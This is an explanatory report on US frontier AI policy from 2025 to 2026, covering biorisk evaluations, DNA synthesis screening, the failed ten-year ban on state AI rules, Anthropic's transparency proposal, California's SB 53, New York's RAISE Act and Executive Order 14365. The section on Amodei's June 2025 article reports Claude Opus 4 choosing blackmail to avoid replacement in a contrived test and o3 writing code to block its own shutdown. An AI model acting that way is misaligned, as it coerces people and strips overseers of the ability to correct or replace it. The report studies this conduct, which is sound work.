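The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody in Anthropic's trial had to make anything. The company called such trials much weaker than real-world evidence, because an attacker also needs materials, persistence and manual skill. The groups were small, and Anthropic built the model, designed the test and set the pass mark, though Deloitte did the grading.

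In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory experiment in which eight people carried out basic, harmless procedures. Those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet. That result alone counts against the warning. But both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many experts suppose. If so, good information could matter more. The experiment was too small and simple to settle this, and in 2025 Anthropic was helping to sponsor a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

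Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most of the published multiple-choice tests. Once that happens, a test can't distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Of the seven developers the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared that July, only Anthropic had reported a better kind of test, a trial with human participants.

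Evidence that language models help novices with written biology tasks has since become stronger. A 2023 experiment found no significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and plans written with the internet alone. In a later experiment, researchers tested novices on eight sets of biology problems. Those with free use of several leading 2025 models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, did significantly better on nearly all the sets than those with only the internet. The problems were on paper, however, so the results don't show that the same people could have done the laboratory work.

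Developers and security specialists remained worried in 2026. In August, OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 August update* that it was treating even the models it offered to ordinary ChatGPT users as High in biology. The same month, a Harvard group led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, formerly President Biden's homeland security adviser, warned in *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) that abilities once confined to state weapons programmes were increasingly available to others. The group attributed this to cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation as well as to AI. This judgement is plausible, but it does not measure how much of the danger comes from AI.

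### What the companies asked for

The companies' requests in 2025 were modest compared with the danger they described. Anthropic wanted to do more testing with governments, because their intelligence agencies know things about would-be attackers that a company can't. It praised its work with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, and with Britain's AI Security Institute, both of which tested its models before release under voluntary agreements. Anthropic also wanted developers to publish their safety frameworks and the results of dangerous-capability tests, and it welcomed federal plans to tighten screening of DNA orders.

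Of these, only publication could have become an obligation for AI companies, and only if lawmakers required it. Companies can decline voluntary testing. Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in September 2025 that would have made testing mandatory. Anthropic did not call for mandatory testing until June 2026.

DNA screening requirements apply to a different industry, the companies that make DNA to order from sequences customers send them. To screen an order, a supplier checks who the customer is and compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The idea is that an attacker who gets good instructions from a model still needs someone to supply the material.

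In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), so the request had some support within the industry that would have to do the screening. Three weeks later Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, raised the subject with Kratsios at the White House. Ossoff (2026) quoted the signatories' warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers protecting the public would erode.

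### Washington's response

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It dealt mainly with experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, but it also directed the White House science office to revise or replace the DNA-screening rules that the Biden administration had attached to federal research funding in April 2024. The replacement was due in about three months but came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

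The new policy is stricter than the old one. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software verified by NIST, the federal standards institute, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, will have to refuse any job that the screening software has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

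The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money, which is its largest gap. 王 (2026) relays several more objections in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought that a determined attacker could work around the 50-nucleotide minimum. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy leaves existing benchtop machines in use, and that pathogens can be modified without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

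A later president could also withdraw the policy. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had already urged Congress to put screening into law, arguing that suppliers won't invest if the rules change with each administration. Members of both parties have introduced bills in the House and Senate. The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). By November, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, was hoping for a law early in the next Congress.

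In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Dropping "safety" from the name was in line with Vance's speech in Paris, but the centre continued its voluntary testing, and biological weapons remained among the risks it was to examine. The biosecurity part of July's AI Action Plan relied on CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks and called for stronger DNA screening. By late 2026 the call for screening had led to the November policy, but testing was still voluntary and CAISI could not stop a model's release.

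The Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but has no system for checking that countries comply, and the United States had opposed creating one for more than two decades. On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Washington Times (2025) reported that he linked the proposal to COVID, which he blamed on reckless experiments.

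Trump did not explain how AI would police the Biological Weapons Convention, and his proposal would place no limit on AI itself. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that he spent less than two minutes on the subject and finds little substance in what he said. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, thought that the treaty's members should stop analysing the details and use the political opening. A year later, they had made little progress. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after a session in August 2026 they had five negotiating days left to agree on recommendations in seven areas, including verification, for a conference in 2027. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismissed calls for an international agreement on AI and biological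 weapons as "disconnected from reality".

### Why the response was warmer

The executives' warnings can't have started these policies. Trump signed his order on biological research 17 days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and DNA screening is much older than either. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups had screening software for suppliers by the mid-2000s. When AI companies began to press for screening, officials already had a policy to improve, but they had nothing comparable for mass unemployment.

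Screening was also easier politically. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, credits the policy's momentum to national-security concerns in both parties, biosecurity incidents, and support from the DNA industry. Suppliers that already pay for screening have a commercial reason to support a universal rule, since it removes their disadvantage against competitors that skip it. Hopkins also lists regulatory capture among the risks. Republicans who rejected "AI safety" could back screening as a defence against terrorists or as a response to COVID, without accepting a general case for regulating AI.

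The most important factor was probably that an administration that wanted to speed up AI could agree to screening without giving anything up. Screening does not delay a model or reveal anything about how a developer trained it.

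## The proposed federal disclosure law and the ten-year ban on state rules

A disclosure law, unlike DNA screening, would put duties on AI developers themselves. Amodei and Anthropic asked for one in June and July 2025. Republicans in Congress were then seeking a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI rules, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate rejected the ban. Members of both parties had drafted versions of a disclosure law by December 2026, but Congress had not passed one.

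### A ten-year ban

The ban was part of the House's version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package at the centre of Trump's domestic agenda. The wording that Fortune (2025) quoted barred states and local governments from enforcing any of their own rules on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". That last category can include software as ordinary as a program that ranks job applicants, so the ban reached far beyond frontier models. Before the vote, House Republicans limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The interstate commerce limit made little difference, because almost any commercial AI product crosses state lines.

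The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, noted that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later regretted voting for it. She could have defeated the package by voting against it.

According to a memo hosted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, states could still pass AI laws but probably wouldn't if they couldn't enforce them. The ban would have blocked enforcement of disclosure laws as well as stricter ones, since a state that requires a developer to publish a safety plan is regulating an AI model.

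Supporters argued that companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. "AI doesn't understand state borders," said Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican. They also warned that a patchwork would slow American firms in their competition with China. The argument is strongest for frontier models, because a developer trains one model for the whole country, so a large state with strict rules can in effect set them for everyone else. The argument is weaker for a landlord's screening software or a driverless taxi, which a state can regulate locally. It also supports having one national rule, which the budget bill did not contain. House Democrats from California raised this objection in a letter to Senate leaders, released by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), which said the ban came "without any meaningful federal alternative".

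### The link to broadband money

Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. A budget bill needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that are "extraneous" to federal spending and revenue, and a ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money.

MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* describes how each chamber tried to tie the ban on state rules to federal spending. The House gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its technology with commercial AI, and supporters argued that state rules might interfere. Some observers were sceptical, and it is hard to see how a state law on hiring software would stop a federal department from upgrading its technology.

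On 5 June Cruz's committee released a text that instead attached the ban to BEAD, a federal programme of about $42 billion to build fast internet connections in places that lack them. Under the wording printed in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding*, the government could not commit the programme's money to a state that broke the ban. States could formally refuse, but a poor rural state could hardly afford to. Later in June Republicans rewrote the condition and began calling the ban a "temporary pause". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought the revised text could still put all of the programme's funding at risk. Tying the ban to broadband money was meant to get it past the Byrd rule, but it gave rural Republicans a reason to oppose the ban that had little to do with AI.

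### Amodei's article of 5 June 2025

The New York Times published an opinion article by Amodei on the day the committee released its text. He called the motives behind the ban understandable. But, as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports, he thought a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that could fundamentally change the world within two years. If Congress blocked state rules without a plan of its own, he argued, the country would get "the worst of both worlds".

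Amodei's article opens with a chatbot that learns it is about to be shut down and threatens to tell its user's wife about his affair. He wrote that Claude Opus 4 had shown it could do this in Anthropic's own tests a few weeks earlier. He added that it had happened only in an "extreme experimental situation", and compared the test to putting an aircraft in a wind tunnel.

The set-up was highly artificial. Anthropic's researchers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, according to a passage of the system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, a limit that Quartz takes from Anthropic's own report. The Decoder reports that it chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even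 when researchers told it that its replacement would have similar values.

The researchers had built the scenario to draw out blackmail, so the 84% figure does not indicate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The result does show that Anthropic's training had not ruled the behaviour out. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, describes a follow-up in which Anthropic tested 16 models and found that models from other companies behaved similarly.

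OODA Loop's *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook* includes further examples from Amodei. In another stress test, OpenAI's o3 had at times written code to prevent its own shutdown. Google had said a version of its Gemini model was getting close to being able to help people carry out cyberattacks. Some tests also showed models getting better at skills needed to make biological and other weapons.

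These examples support a disclosure requirement more than they support letting states make their own rules. The public knew about the blackmail test because Anthropic chose to publish it, and another developer could have kept a similar result private. But no state yet required frontier developers to publish such results, so Amodei was defending what states might do in the future.

He wanted a national transparency standard instead of the ban. Developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, explain how they planned to reduce the risks, and say what they had done after the tests to make a model safe enough to release. Congress could use the information to decide whether to go further. Meanwhile, states could pass narrow transparency laws, which the national standard could later supersede.

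So Amodei was willing to see federal law override state law, but unlike Cruz, he wanted Congress to write the federal rule before it took the states' powers away.

### The Senate's vote, 1 July 2025

Many Republicans outside Washington opposed the ban too. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors against it. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators felt their states already had valuable AI rules and objected to putting popular internet grants at risk.

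Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, at first opposed the ban, partly because it would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She then agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt certain kinds of state law. Critics said the exemptions would do little, because states still could not enforce a rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, citing "problems with the language", according to PBS. She and three other senators, including the Democrat Maria Cantwell, offered an amendment to remove the ban.

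The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in the early hours of 1 July. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted against. The Senate passed the bill later that day, and Trump signed it on 4 July without the ban.

The vote count exaggerates how unpopular the idea was. The Center for American Progress (2025) argued that the ban failed because of how its drafters had shaped it to fit the budget rules, and that it would be wrong to conclude that almost every senator opposed overriding state AI laws. This seems right, because once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had little to gain by publicly backing a measure that was going to fail, and nobody knows how many would have voted for the five-year version.

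AI executives deserve little credit for the ban's defeat. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the ban as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, with support from Sacks and Kratsios in the White House. Altman had told Cruz's committee in May that a single light federal approach sounded "great". Amodei was the exception among the industry's leaders, but his concerns differed from those the senators gave. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. Cruz blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", among others. Amodei's article may have helped slightly, but Blackburn and the Republican state officials had their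 own reasons.

### Anthropic's framework of July 2025

Six days after the vote, Anthropic turned Amodei's idea into a more detailed proposal. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) sets out rules that a state, Congress or an international body could adopt:

- The law would apply only to the largest developers of the most capable models. Lawmakers would pick them out by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. As examples, Anthropic suggested annual revenue of around $100 million, or annual spending of around $1 billion on research and development or capital.
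- Each of these developers would need a Secure Development Framework, a plan for assessing and reducing unreasonable risks. It would have to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and with harm from models that act on their own against their developers' intentions.
- The developer would publish the framework on its website, minus sensitive details, and certify that it was following it.
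- When it released a model, the developer would publish a system card summarising its tests, the results and any safeguards the model needed. It would update the card after a substantial revision.
- It would be illegal for a developer to lie about its compliance.

The last item was meant to help whistleblowers. An employee who reports that a company has broken a voluntary promise may have no legal protection, because the company hasn't broken the law. If lying about the promise is illegal, existing whistleblower protections can apply. Anthropic also wanted enforcement to focus on deliberate misconduct.

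The law would have changed little at first for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft, which already had similar frameworks. It would mainly have stopped them from withdrawing their disclosures later, when models were more powerful and the results perhaps more embarrassing. But it would have let developers use a powerful new model internally without publishing a system card, because that duty began only at release. It also would not have required every framework to cover cyberattacks, which Amodei had cited a month earlier.

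Anthropic's proposal did not require any particular test or result. Anthropic had chosen its own limit of 2.8 for the uplift in its biological-weapons trial. Under the proposed law, another developer could have set the limit at 10, or used multiple-choice questions instead of a trial, and still complied as long as it described its methods and followed them. The government would have had no power to stop a release, even if the published results were alarming.

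Anthropic defended requiring only disclosure by arguing that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive", since methods of testing models go out of date within months. It said companies, governments and researchers might need months or years to agree on better methods, and in the meantime disclosure would show policymakers whether they needed to do more. The biology tests support the claim that methods date quickly, since a law that required one of the published multiple-choice tests in 2024 would have been nearly useless by 2025.

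But this is an argument against writing tests into a statute, not against an agency that can update its tests or hold back a model while specialists examine it. Anthropic gave no separate reason for leaving out such a power, except its general wish not to impede innovation.

Transparency was, as Axios put it, a light-touch approach, and so a plausible request to an administration with no interest in strict rules. It also appealed to some people who disliked AI regulation in general. Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, told the libertarian magazine Reason that national transparency rules were "absolutely the way to go". But he doubted that American law could do much about a catastrophic system built abroad, and worried that the law might obstruct people who wanted to use AI for defence. His point about foreign developers is fair, but it applies equally to every domestic limit.

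### The AI Action Plan and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan mainly aimed for faster growth through less regulation, more data centres and power, and exports of American AI to allies. It did not recommend that Congress require developers to disclose anything.

The plan kept a milder version of Cruz's funding idea. It told federal agencies to avoid sending AI funding to states with burdensome AI rules, but left states free to pass "prudent" laws. The Alliance for the Future welcomed the prospect that states with "clear, effective AI policies" would be better placed for federal support. The White House included that remark in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan*, a page of endorsements that also includes one from Anthropic. Anthropic praised the sections on infrastructure and safety testing, and asked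 for "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and strong export controls.

On 29 September 2025, the day California enacted SB 53, Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which went much further than Anthropic had requested. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about their models on request, including the underlying code and training data. A developer that didn't comply would be barred from releasing its model, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it released the model anyway.

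Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would choose its own tests and report on them, whereas the bill would have government officials do the testing and bar a developer that refused from selling its product. This falls short of a licence because the bill set no score that a model had to reach, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive a worrying report and release the model anyway. However, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and that system might be much stricter.

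In 2025 no frontier developer had asked for anything like Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal, even though some developers' executives were warning about their own products.

### Federal disclosure legislation in December 2026

Cruz kept trying to override state AI rules. His September 2025 framework included the idea, alongside his SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies seek relief from federal rules they said were holding them back. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new language against state enforcement. That effort did not produce a law either, and in December Trump issued an executive order against state AI rules instead.

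The proposals of 2026 looked more like the bargain Amodei had described, with federal duties in return for limits on the states. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden state laws for three years rather than ten, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier models but advised against passing it as written. It wanted narrower limits on state law and somewhat stronger federal powers.

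Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with Trahan as a cosponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers would publish much the same kinds of document that Anthropic had proposed a year earlier. They would also have to report serious incidents and submit to independent audits, with duties that vary with the developer's size. The audits would improve on self-certification because someone outside the company would check its statements.

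None of this has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, including one with disclosure, incident-reporting and audit duties. That week, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess lasting until early November so that members could pass AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

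By then, some senators were negotiating over requirements that went beyond disclosure. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, were working on a bill to make developers design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also override state AI laws. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in court. Sixteen months earlier, Cruz had invited Altman to condemn government approval of models before release. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing about who should run the tests.

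Anthropic's position had also changed. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei explained that the company had chosen transparency in 2025 so that the evidence it produced could guide more precise laws later. He now thought the risks were clear enough for "more serious and binding regulation", and that the modest law he had asked for in 2025, which Congress had not yet passed, was no longer sufficient.

States have gone further. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI bills up to June 2026, finds that modest state measures modelled on industry practice have become law while the most demanding have failed. A federal disclosure law would therefore replace or add to duties that states already impose on the largest developers, which is why so much of the debate in Congress is now about preemption.

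The unfinished bills will lapse in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. But they find it unclear what form legislation will take, and some incoming House committee leaders are already resisting a special AI panel that might intrude on their jurisdiction. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that an ordinary bill usually needs. A bill would also need the signature of Trump, who wrote in September 2026 that his administration "will not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

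## The California and New York laws, and the order against state rules

While Congress argued about a disclosure law, three states passed their own. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December, eight days after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois followed in July 2026. All three laws make the largest developers publish safety plans, but none lets officials stop a model's release.

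### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers two groups of companies, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

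The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The definition does not include mass unemployment.

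A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal did not require summaries about internal use.

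Developers of any size above the computing threshold must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's files, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
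- a developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour.

From 2027 the emergency office will publish an annual summary of these reports, but Johnson (2025) notes that it will be anonymised, so readers won't know which models were involved.

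SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing it. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

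Only the attorney general can seek fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, hiding an incident, making a false statement about its risks or not following its own framework.

### Three invented developers

The thresholds are easier to follow with examples. Suppose three companies each release a model this year:

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
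|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation (operations) | 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Revenue last year | $20 million | $80 million | $20 billion |
| Spent on training computation | $50 million | $150 million | $3 billion |
| Must publish basic facts about the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must report critical incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must publish and follow a framework | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum SB 53 fine per violation | None | None | $1 million |

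Alder has no legal obligations, and would have none even if it were as rich as Cedar. But if it fine-tunes its model with another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and Alder becomes a frontier developer.

Birch must publish a report giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. The report could fit on one web page. Birch must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so SB 53 sets no fine if Birch fails to report one. Its duties would be the same if investors had given it $10 billion, because investment isn't revenue. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue can therefore train a frontier model without publishing a safety framework.

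Cedar owes everything on the list. At its level of revenue, it earns the maximum fine for one violation about every 26 minutes.

### Why Newsom signed it

SB 53 keeps the size-based threshold that Newsom had objected to in SB 1047. It requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, which only partly addresses his objection. The state Senate passed the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the same margin as for SB 1047.

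SB 53 changed the duties much more, dropping SB 1047's requirements for a shutdown mechanism, a pre-release assessment and yearly outside audits. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 called it "light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for the safety plans.

Newsom had also helped to shape the replacement. After the 2024 veto, he convened a group of AI experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, rebuilt SB 53 around their advice on 9 July 2025, two days after Anthropic published its similar proposal, as he explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. In another release, Wiener presented the bill as a way to write into law promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. By signing it, Newsom could act on his experts' report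 without requiring much more of the largest companies than they had already promised.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Its co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the prospect of better data about frontier systems but still wanted a federal standard (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI did not support the bill. In an August 2025 public letter to Newsom, it argued that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It also suggested that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains a much narrower version of this idea, allowing the emergency office to accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

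Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, raised a related objection after Newsom signed the law. He said it had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups but regulated how companies develop AI, which he thought would slow innovation and entrench the biggest players. Meta had not endorsed the bill, but called it a positive step once it was law.

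The argument about start-ups is weak against SB 53 because a company like Birch would need perhaps a few days to comply. The argument would be stronger if other states added different duties or lowered the revenue threshold.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. According to Mondaq, it applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. They would have had to adopt a safety protocol before releasing a model, review it every year and report incidents within 72 hours. IAPP puts the maximum fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

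Two other parts of the bill would have made a larger difference. One would have required developers to report events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A spokesman for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that reportable incidents could include "events that haven't yet led to harm". The other would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk itself, but the attorney general could have sued if it judged badly. This came close to a limit on release, and SB 53 has no similar provision.

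Hochul signed the bill only after lawmakers agreed to change it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Birch, which spent $150 million on computation, would have been a large developer under the original bill but isn't one under the final law.

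New York kept its 72-hour deadline, a fifth of the time California normally allows. It also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That office may matter more than the shorter deadline because it can add detail to the law as models change, without waiting for legislators. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

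Both states' laws require less of developers than the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Alder, which has no duties under California's law, would have all of these if it sold its model in Europe. From August 2026 the European Commission could fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, so Cedar could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code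 of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

### The defence bill and Executive Order 14365

After the ten-year ban failed in July 2025, Republican leaders in the House looked for another way to override state AI laws. In November they considered adding an override to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year, often with measures attached that would struggle to pass alone. Trump supported a single federal standard. Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed taking away states' power to regulate AI. By early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had conceded that the defence bill was the wrong place for the override.

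Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. A president can't repeal a state law by order, as DeSantis pointed out, so Trump had to use indirect means. The text, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains these main steps:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
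- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that force companies to alter truthful outputs or to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- States on that list would lose leftover money from BEAD, the broadband programme that Cruz had tried to use in June. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions for their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state rules.
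- Sacks and Kratsios would draft a law for Congress to override state AI laws that conflict with the order.

That draft had to leave in place state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. The order did not exempt frontier safety laws, although it allowed other topics to be added. Trump criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false answers. But the order's references to compulsory disclosure and a federal reporting standard could easily apply to SB 53.

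The task force could argue, as Trump's order suggests, that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. This would be hard to prove against SB 53, which treats out-of-state developers the same as Californian ones. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers keep pigs, even though most of the farms it affected were in other states. The First Amendment argument is more serious. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with categories of content such as hate speech. California could reply that a safety framework is closer to a factual product warning, but a framework also contains a company's opinions about uncertain risks.

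The funding condition was also legally awkward, because the Senate had rejected a similar broadband condition five months earlier. Trump limited the new condition to money left over from the main construction grants and applied it only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

### What followed the order

The order deterred neither New York nor Illinois. In 2026 the administration's best-documented actions were against state laws that don't deal with catastrophic risk. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July again criticised Colorado's discrimination law, which the state had already repealed. The Justice Department also supported xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*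 (2026) describes the department's August filing as a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in a case between other parties.

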